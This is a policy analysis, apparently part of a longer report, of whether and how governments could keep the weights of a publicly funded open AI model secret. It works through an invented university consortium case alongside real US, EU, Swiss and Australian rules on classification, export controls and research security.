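The biosecurity board could not find a good way to let health officials use the flu data without also giving them the details, but the consortium could let approved scientists use the model without giving them the weights. It could keep the weights on its own computers and let the scientists send the model questions, study its answers and run many tests. That would be a much smaller loss for science than a classification order, but researchers who wanted to examine the weights themselves or adapt the model freely would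 still have to wait.

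## A worked case: an order in month eighteen

A file of weights is much easier to copy than a cipher device or a virus, so the effect of a secrecy order depends heavily on how many copies exist and who has them. To illustrate this, the consortium's project, budget and test results are invented, but the grant conditions, university policies and clearance waiting times are real.

Three American universities have a two-year NSF grant of $20 million to train a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The project employs 60 people, including 25 foreign nationals and 18 doctoral students. Salaries cost about $500,000 a month. The main training run took twenty weeks, used $8 million of computing and saved 40 checkpoints at equal intervals. The universities plan to put the final weights online in month twenty.

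In month eighteen, an outside evaluator has the newest checkpoint attack a simulation of the controllers that run the power supply on some military bases. It succeeds in seven of ten attempts, using previously unreported flaws, while the best public model succeeds once. Tests of older checkpoints find the ability only in the last eight. Suppose officials can meet the requirements for classification, including government control of the weights, which is doubtful.

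### Where the copies are

At two bytes per parameter, a common format, one copy of the weights takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. The 40 checkpoints together take up 5.6 terabytes. By month eighteen, copies have spread well beyond the computers that trained the model.

| Location | Copies | Total size | Copies with the dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster at the lead university | 40 | 5.6 TB | 8 |
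| Backup system on another campus | 40 | 5.6 TB | 8 |
| Two partner universities | 10 | 1.4 TB | 10 |
| Rented cloud account | 3 | 0.42 TB | 3 |
| Outside evaluator | 1 | 0.14 TB | 1 |
| Researchers' own computers | 12, compressed | 0.42 TB | 12 |
| Total | 106 | 13.58 TB | 42 |

The twelve compressed copies use half a byte per parameter, so each is only 35 gigabytes. The table also leaves out the files that let a training run resume after a crash. These hold the program's working state as well as the weights, so at a typical 14 bytes per parameter each would be nearly a terabyte. Someone who searched only for 140-gigabyte files would miss both kinds of file, along with the deleted files that many storage systems keep for a while.

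A full copy of the weights takes less than two minutes to send over a university connection of 10 gigabits per second, so a search that begins the day after the alarming test may already be too late.

### The first 30 days

The lead researcher first notifies the program officer at NSF and leaves the records of the attacks out of the message. The decision then probably goes to the Defense Department, which has 30 days to make it.

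Nothing is classified yet, but the team has to handle the 42 dangerous copies and the attack records as if they were classified. It can still discuss the training method and write up unrelated results. Deciding whether to warn the company that makes the controllers is harder, because the company can't fix flaws it doesn't know about. The team should ask the Defense Department on the first day for permission to warn it. If officials classify the details, the 2009 executive order still lets an agency head share them in an emergency with people who lack clearances, to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency has to keep the disclosure small, and the information stays classified.

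If a classification order follows, nearly everyone loses access to the final model. Two of the Americans consult for a defense laboratory and already have clearances, but the other 33 don't. The 25 foreign nationals have almost no chance of regaining access, because the government normally gives clearances only to citizens, with rare and limited exceptions for foreigners whose expertise it needs.

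The grant can't restore anyone's access, because under NSF's *Grant General Conditions (GC-1)* (2026), a grantee does not receive access to classified information. Another agency would have to sponsor the clearances. It would first have to establish that each person needed access, and it would probably choose a few people.

Those people would then wait months for their clearances. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site, reports that a contractor's first Top Secret clearance recently took 243 days on average: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide. A Secret clearance took 197 days. The consortium's grant has about 183 days left, so even the average Secret clearance would arrive about two weeks after the grant ended.

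Official figures can look much better. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 60 days for the investigations that include Top Secret cases and 40 for those that include Secret ones, but these figures cover only the investigation stage of the fastest 90 percent of cases. Government-wide averages also include a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out, so the contractor figures are a better guide for a university. The wait could get longer, because pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year.

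The training cluster can't store the classified files either. Agencies have to prevent unauthorized people from accessing classified information on computers. This cluster is connected to the internet, serves other research groups, and has administrators without clearances. The same problem rules out the partner universities' machines, the cloud account and the researchers' own computers. Officials would probably move one copy to a secure facility and tell the universities to erase the rest.

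NSF could help find the copies, because its conditions give the agency and federal inspectors access to records of the award and to the people who worked on it. But those conditions don't authorize anyone to wipe a university's disks. Technicians might also have to take the shared cluster offline for several days, which would interrupt unrelated research.

### University rules on classified work

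Many university policies assume that the university can refuse secrecy before a project begins. Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969, last updated in 2016) bars research programs that require secrecy, apart from listed exceptions. Harvard University's *Openness in Research* (2014) rules out classified research, with rare exceptions for work crucial to the university's mission. The University System of New Hampshire's *Classified Work* policy withholds support for classified work on campus. OMAI, the real open-model project that NSF funds, has one of its teams at the University of New Hampshire.

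A university would not violate such a policy by receiving an unexpected order, but it might have nowhere on campus to continue the classified part of the project. Arranging an exception or finding another site could take months.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Policy on Restricted Research* (1988) partly solves the problem by confining classified work to separate units, such as the Software Engineering Institute, which professors can join as consultants or on formal leave. But it also requires the lead researcher to tell all project members about any restrictions before the work starts or before they join, which is no longer possible in month eighteen. The University of Louisville's *Classified or Sensitive Research* policy at least provides for projects whose status changes from sensitive to classified.

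The 18 doctoral students would have the most to lose. At Carnegie Mellon University, restricted work can't earn academic credit or count toward a professor's promotion until the restriction ends. Under Colorado State University's *Classified Research* policy, students can't use classified results in a thesis until they can freely share the procedures, data and analysis. Students employed on classified contracts there also don't receive the tuition scholarships that graduate assistants normally get.

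If the order covers only the last eight checkpoints, a student could redo some experiments on an earlier checkpoint. That would save many theses, but not a thesis about why the dangerous ability appeared.

### If nothing is public yet

An order can achieve the most before the consortium publishes any weights. The 42 dangerous copies are in known places, and the people holding them have a reason to cooperate because of their jobs or contracts. If officials secure every copy, they could keep the model from criminals and foreign governments until another developer releases one with the same capability.

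They do have to secure every copy, because a single leak would defeat the purpose of securing the others. Server logs, if the universities kept them, can show who downloaded a checkpoint, but are less useful for finding a compressed file that someone moved to a portable drive months earlier.

The order also leaves the code, the data and the 32 older checkpoints open. Training from one checkpoint to the next took half a week and $200,000 of computing, so someone who resumed from checkpoint 32 could reach the first dangerous version in half a week on a similar cluster. A careful university would forbid its staff to do this. Officials might want to classify several older checkpoints too, but they would then have to describe the damage from models that can't yet carry out the attack.

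Under the order, the project would lose the final model and, at least for work on that model, more than 40 percent of the staff who built it. The consortium could still publish its training method and an older checkpoint, but other scientists could not check its claims about the final model.

### If intermediate checkpoints are public

Now suppose the consortium published checkpoints 10, 20 and 30 as it went along. None can carry out the attack, but checkpoint 30 is close to one that can.

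| Starting point | To the first dangerous checkpoint | To the final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.5 weeks, $6.6 million | 20 weeks, $8 million |
| Checkpoint 30 | 1.5 weeks, $600,000 | 5 weeks, $2 million |

These estimates are for a newcomer who has the consortium's code and data, a cluster of the same size, and staff who know how to use it. Secrecy would still stop a small criminal group that wanted a finished tool. A foreign intelligence service could probably afford $600,000, so the order might delay it by only a few weeks.

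If the ability developed gradually from ordinary programming data, anyone who continued the training would probably get it too. But if the team added a set of hacking exercises after checkpoint 30, keeping those exercises secret might do more good than hiding the weights, though it would be harder to defend in court.

After the order, outsiders who had received a checkpoint every few weeks would notice that the releases had stopped at checkpoint 30, and could guess that something important happened soon afterwards. The team couldn't give them the full reason. People who had built tools on the public checkpoints would lose the improved version they expected, and some might try to train it themselves.

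### If the final weights are public

In the third version of the story, the consortium works faster and puts the final weights online in month seventeen, before the evaluation. Within a month, people have downloaded 2,000 copies, and websites in several countries host copies too. Even if officials persuaded people to delete 99 percent of the downloaded copies, 20 would remain, and anyone with one could share it worldwide.

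An order could still make the universities take down the official page and stop the team from releasing an improved version. It might slow casual users who don't know where else to look, but it would do almost nothing to stop a determined attacker and would probably fail the damage test.

The order would still place a heavy burden on the project. The consortium's own researchers would have to treat the model as secret while people outside it went on using the model. They would also need permission to discuss the attack with the company that makes the controllers, just when the company most needed their help. Officials would do better to leave the weights unclassified, ask the team to warn the company and the affected bases at once, and perhaps pay for the repairs.

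### What the agency could do instead

A voluntary delay is the easiest alternative to arrange. NSDD-189 doesn't stop an agency from asking for one, provided the researchers can really refuse. Salaries over a ninety-day delay would total $1.5 million, though most staff could work on something else in the meantime. NSF lets a grantee extend an award once, by up to 12 months, to finish the original work, but provides no extra money.

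A short delay with a fixed end also fits university rules better. Harvard may give sponsors up to 30 days to check a manuscript for patentable ideas or their own confidential information, but it doesn't let them veto publication. Carnegie Mellon treats research as restricted if it requires a delay of more than six months. The voluntary approach fails if one of the three universities refuses or someone leaks a copy. It also helps only with dangers that people can reduce during the delay. Ninety days might be enough to update software but not to replace hardware on dozens of bases.

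Ending the funding would be a poor way to keep the weights secret. By month eighteen, NSF has already paid $9 million for salaries and $8 million for computing, so termination would save only the last $3 million, and the universities could still upload the weights at almost no cost. The directive doesn't require an agency to keep funding a project, but threatening termination to block publication would conflict with the directive's purpose.

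The agency could instead move only the follow-on work to a classified laboratory. This fits the directive well, because officials can decide on classification before they make the new award, and researchers can choose whether to take part. *In the Public Interest* (2002), a report by an MIT faculty panel, recommended a similar division. According to MIT News, it opposed classified research on campus and theses that required a clearance, but supported special facilities for secret work elsewhere. The two consortium members with clearances could start soon, and others could follow after their clearance investigations.

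The weakness of a new classified project is that it does not restrict the existing weights. If they remain unclassified, the consortium can publish them in month twenty, while the laboratory is still hiring.

Releasing a less capable version would preserve more of the open project. The researchers may choose this themselves, or officials may classify the final weights and leave a weaker model open. Under the directive, the agency can't order them to weaken an unclassified model. Publishing checkpoint 30 would take little work, but it would give attackers the head start described above. Training the final model to refuse hacking requests would be worse, since users could train the refusals away.

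A smaller model would be safer. With 7 billion parameters and the same amount of data, it would need about a tenth of the computing, which would cost $800,000 and take two weeks on the same cluster. The team could leave out any data from which the model seemed to have learned the attack, and test the new model before release. But results from a small model can't confirm what the consortium found in a large one, and NSF would have to approve the change in writing if it altered the project's objectives or scope.

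If no weights are public, the agency should probably ask on the first day for a 90-day delay and let the Defense Department decide about classification in the meantime. If the company can repair the controllers by then, the consortium could publish its model a month or so late. If it can't, officials would have a much stronger reason to classify the last few checkpoints, and the universities could still release the smaller model.

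## Publicly funded models outside the United States

NSDD-189 applies only to agencies of the United States government, so it does not bind a Swiss university or an Italian minister who wants to keep a model secret. Some of the open models most similar to the consortium's come from publicly funded teams in Europe, which have to rely on other rules. The nearest equivalents to the directive abroad are research exemptions in export law and, in the European Union, a nonbinding policy on research security.

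### Research exemptions in export law

Many countries base their export controls on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than 40 states that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use items. The members updated the lists at a meeting in Vienna in December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Each member applies the lists through its own law. The European Union applies them in an annex to its dual-use regulation and issued the current version in November 2025 (EU, 2025).

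Notes to both lists exempt technology "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research" from control. Technology is in the public domain if people can pass it on without restriction. Basic scientific research is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn how something works, rather than for a practical purpose.

This definition of research is narrower than the American one because it leaves out applied research. A study of how abilities develop during training might qualify, but a model for chemists or civil servants probably would not. The public-domain exemption should cover the weights anyway, but only once they are online under a permissive license. American export rules can exempt applied research that the team intends to publish, while the European notes exempt applied work only once it is public. The EU regulation also treats putting a file where people outside the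 EU can download it as an export. If the weights were on the control list, the team might therefore need a license to upload them, much as the Dutch government demanded one for Fouchier's bird flu paper.

It is also unclear whether weights are technology or software. The exemption for basic research mentions only technology, so it might not cover weights if officials treated them as software. A separate note exempts software that is already public.

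These exemptions matter only if a control covers the weights, but governments can impose controls without waiting for the common list to change. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, member states may ban the export of an unlisted item, or require a license for it, for reasons of public security. The EU (2021) has given universities non-binding advice on complying with the dual-use rules, but researchers remain responsible for their mistakes.

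Export exemptions don't limit a government's power to classify. An exemption lets a team send something abroad without a license. A government that wanted to make a file secret would use its secrecy laws instead, and the team couldn't rely on the export exemption as a defense.

### Australia's exception for fundamental research

Australia has an exemption closer to the directive. When its parliament tightened export law in 2024, it excluded technology produced through fundamental research, which it defined to include both basic and applied work. The results must be intended for publication or be of a kind that researchers would ordinarily publish. The Australian Parliament's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Bill 2024* (2024) also requires the results to be free of security restrictions on disclosure, "however imposed", whether the restrictions serve Australia or a foreign country.

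The Australian Academy of Science lobbied for the definition for months and, in *Proposed changes to Defence Bill strike a better balance* (2024), welcomed it as compatible with the American system. Lawyers at Gilbert + Tobin called the exception vague but thought lawmakers meant it to reassure academics.

Its supporters also wanted the definition in the act itself. One of them, quoted in the Australian Parliament's *Key issues*, worried that officials could otherwise exclude a research program already under way "at the stroke of a pen". American researchers have less security because a president can revoke NSDD-189 and the Commerce Department can rewrite its exemption, whereas Australian ministers would need parliament to amend the act.

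An AI team might still fall outside the exception. Australia's *Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024* excludes the products of fundamental research from controlled "technology" but not from controlled "software". If weights count as software and fit an entry on Australia's control list, the exception would not cover them, even if the researchers planned to publish. The condition about security restrictions also assumes that governments can impose them by other means, so a classification order would make the exception unavailable rather than violate it.

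### The EU's principle of openness

The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation of 23 May 2024 on enhancing research security* is the broadest European statement on openness. It asks the governments of member states to keep international research "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". It also says that other scientists should be able to find, use and combine the results, with "due consideration to applicable restrictions, including security concerns".

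The first half of that principle sounds like the directive's aim that results stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", but Reagan also named classification as the means of control and forbade other restrictions unless a statute allowed them. The European ministers did neither, so a funder could cite a security concern to withhold an unclassified result and still follow the recommendation. The ministers did ask that any safeguards be proportionate, and wrote that the aim was to manage risk rather than avoid it.

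The text, like American research security policy, is mostly about partners. The ministers want funders to assess risky collaborations before making a grant, considering the subject, the partner's country and the partner's ties to its military. They note that artificial intelligence is one of the four technologies the EU chose to assess first. They also want universities to limit access to especially sensitive laboratories and data to people who need it. A European university could limit access to unfinished model weights in the same way. An American agency that imposed this limit on unclassified fundamental research would probably violate NSDD-189, which bars restrictions on the conduct of such research unless a statute allows them.

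The EU Council's recommendation on research security has no legal force. The Academic Cooperation Association's *Adoption of Council recommendation on research security* describes it as "void of binding provisions". Ministers also stated that national security is the exclusive responsibility of each member state. An Italian research team could cite the recommendation's principle of openness to its government, but would need a different law to resist a secrecy order.

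That may change a little. In October 2025 the EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, promised to put research security into binding law (European Commission, *Commission announces new measures to strengthen research security*, 2025). On December 2, 2026, the Commission proposed a law to protect the freedom of scientific research (ABC Color, *Bruselas propone blindar la libertad científica*, 2026). It would be an EU regulation, which binds member states directly. EU-LIFE, an alliance of research institutes, notes in *ERA Act proposal* (2026) that the European Parliament and the Council can now begin discussing it. Maassen and Palmowski welcomed the proposal in *The EU's ERA Act will protect research freedom* (2026) but expected it to take a long time to become law. Even if it passes, it is unlikely to settle when a member state may classify research, because the EU's treaties leave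 national security to member states.

### Apertus in Switzerland

Apertus is a real model of the same size as the one in the worked case. Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on September 2, 2025 (Public AI, *With love, from Switzerland*, 2025). Apertus 1.5, released on July 24, 2026, can also interpret images and sound. CSCS (2026) describes the model as fully open, with public training data and code, and says the team plans regular updates.

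The release announcement does not name an owner of the weights. The two universities, both federal institutions, probably hold any rights that exist, since their researchers developed the model. Public employees produced the weights on a public supercomputer, so the Swiss government has a closer connection to them than an American agency has to weights from a private university. This connection might make it easier to treat the weights as official information, although the Swiss constitution guarantees freedom of research.

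Before a release, the government would also have practical power. The supercomputing center could suspend a training run or lock the files while officials decided what to do. An early order could work because most copies would still be on a few Swiss machines.

A Swiss order could take down the official Apertus page and stop the next version, but it would not reach most copies of the versions already published. The license, Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, change and share the model, and it does not allow the universities to withdraw that permission. *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported more than four million downloads, and AI Singapore has built a version of its own model on Apertus. At launch, Public AI, which offers the model to users abroad, distributed it across 20 computing clusters in at least five countries. Current AI has built a chatbot on Apertus that EPFL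 neither runs nor manages, according to *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* (Petersen).

The Swiss team also published intermediate checkpoints, according to a forum post titled *Apertus*. As in the worked case, outsiders could continue training from one of these checkpoints while the team waited for permission.

Ibrahim (2026), in *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web*, reported in October that open-weight models such as Apertus could help defend against cyberattacks but that criminals could exploit the same abilities. This concern is common to open-weight models, and there is little reason yet to single out Apertus. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said it was not meant to compete with the best private models, and its weaknesses on important tasks still limit its use.

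### Models funded by the European Union

The EU supports open models in several ways, and the form of support affects who could keep the weights secret. The table compares three of these models with Apertus. The owners listed are inferred from who made each model, because the release announcements mostly name a license but not an owner.

| Model | Public support | License | Likely owner of the weights | Status |
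|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputer | Apache 2.0 | ETH Zurich and EPFL | Public |
| EuroLLM-22B | An EU research grant | Apache 2.0 | Members of the project | Public since December 2025 |
| EUROPA | Time on EU supercomputers | Open source, license not announced | Domyn and its partners | In development |
| EU Institutional LLM | The European Commission made it | Apache 2.0 | The Commission, for its changes to an existing model | Available to EU organizations since July 2026 |

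EuroLLM-22B most closely resembles an American grant project. The European Open Source AI Index lists it as the work of a collaborative project under Horizon Europe, the EU's main research program. Like American grants, EU research grants normally let the organizations that produce the results keep them. The technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes the release of the models, training data and code, so an outsider could rebuild much of the work without the weights.

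EUROPA matters more for a decision about secrecy because its weights are not yet public and it is meant to be much more capable. In June 2026 the European Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model that performs "at the forefront of global AI capabilities", according to the Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium* (2026). The competition was for a model with more than 400 billion parameters. The winner receives up to 2.5 percent of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year, according to the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), and is expected to make its models widely available.

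If tests of EUROPA revealed a dangerous ability, the quickest way to delay the model would probably be for the supercomputer operators to pause the work, if the access agreement allowed it. They could also preserve the files. A secrecy order would more likely come from Italy or another member state under its own security law. Whether that law covered a company's weights would depend on the country, so the rules could differ among the members of a consortium that spans several countries.

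A public body can restrict access to a model without classifying it, as the European Commission did with the third model, the EU Institutional LLM. The Commission's translation department built it by training an existing model from the French company Mistral AI on official translations. Slator (2026) reports that the model has a permissive Apache license but is available only to legal entities based in the EU. The license lets recipients share the model, so the limit controls only who gets the first copies. It might keep out casual foreign users for a while, but it would be a poor way to contain a dangerous model.

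No government appears to have tried to classify any of these models. The announcements and news reports about them mention no such attempt, though a secret order might leave no public record.

### American money and foreign partners

If one of the consortium's partner universities were in Zurich and held five of the 42 dangerous copies in the worked case, American officials could secure the other 37 and still fail to keep the model secret.

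The Swiss university received its copies lawfully, while the project was unclassified. An American classification order has no force in Swiss law, so it could not require the university to erase them. The order would still bind the American partners, who could not send the university a newer checkpoint or discuss the test results with colleagues who had helped build the model. But the university could put its copies online unless Swiss law or its own agreements prevented it.

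The agreements might give American officials some influence. If Zurich received money from the American award, it might have accepted terms on records, reporting or data handling, and it could lose the rest of the money. A contract claim for breaking those terms would be slow and couldn't recall a published file.

American export law also covers some transfers between foreign countries when the technology came from the United States. This would not help officials restrict the weights while they qualified for the fundamental research exemption. If the Commerce Department removed the exemption, it could threaten a foreign university with penalties, and a university that relied on American chips or partners might comply.

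Officials could also put pressure on American companies such as Hugging Face, which hosts Apertus, and the chipmaker AMD, which owns a co-leader of OpenEuroLLM. ELLIS's *OpenEuroLLM* describes a €37.4 million project with EU funding that promises open data, code and weights. The project's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) names AMD Silo AI as co-leader of its 20 partners, and ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley* reports that AMD bought Silo AI for $665 million. The US government did not fund OpenEuroLLM and has no obvious claim to own or control its weights, so it would have little basis for classifying them. But it might persuade AMD to withdraw its staff or Hugging Face to remove a page. The other partners would keep their files and could host them elsewhere.

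The most promising approach would be to ask the Swiss government to act under its own law. The United States and Australia did something similar when they both classified the SILEX laser enrichment process, but they already had an agreement, and the owners of the process wanted to cooperate. With model weights, the Swiss government might have only days to decide, and it might not share the American view of the danger.

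An American order could have an unintended legal effect in Australia. The Australian exception does not cover research results whose disclosure is restricted for the security of a foreign country. If the consortium had a partner in Melbourne, Australian officials could argue that the American order had ended the exception for the partner's copies. The partner could reply that an order with no force in Australia restricts nothing there, but the words "however imposed" in the exception support the officials' argument. Even then, the partner would need an export license only if the weights were on Australia's control list.

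An agency worried about these risks could try to keep every checkpoint in the United States from the start. If it made that a condition of the award, the consortium might lose its export exemption, and the condition might conflict with the directive's ban on restricting unclassified work. The partners could instead agree among themselves to test each new checkpoint before copying it abroad, and let the team in Zurich use it remotely in the meantime. As with any other pause, they should record that they still intend to publish.
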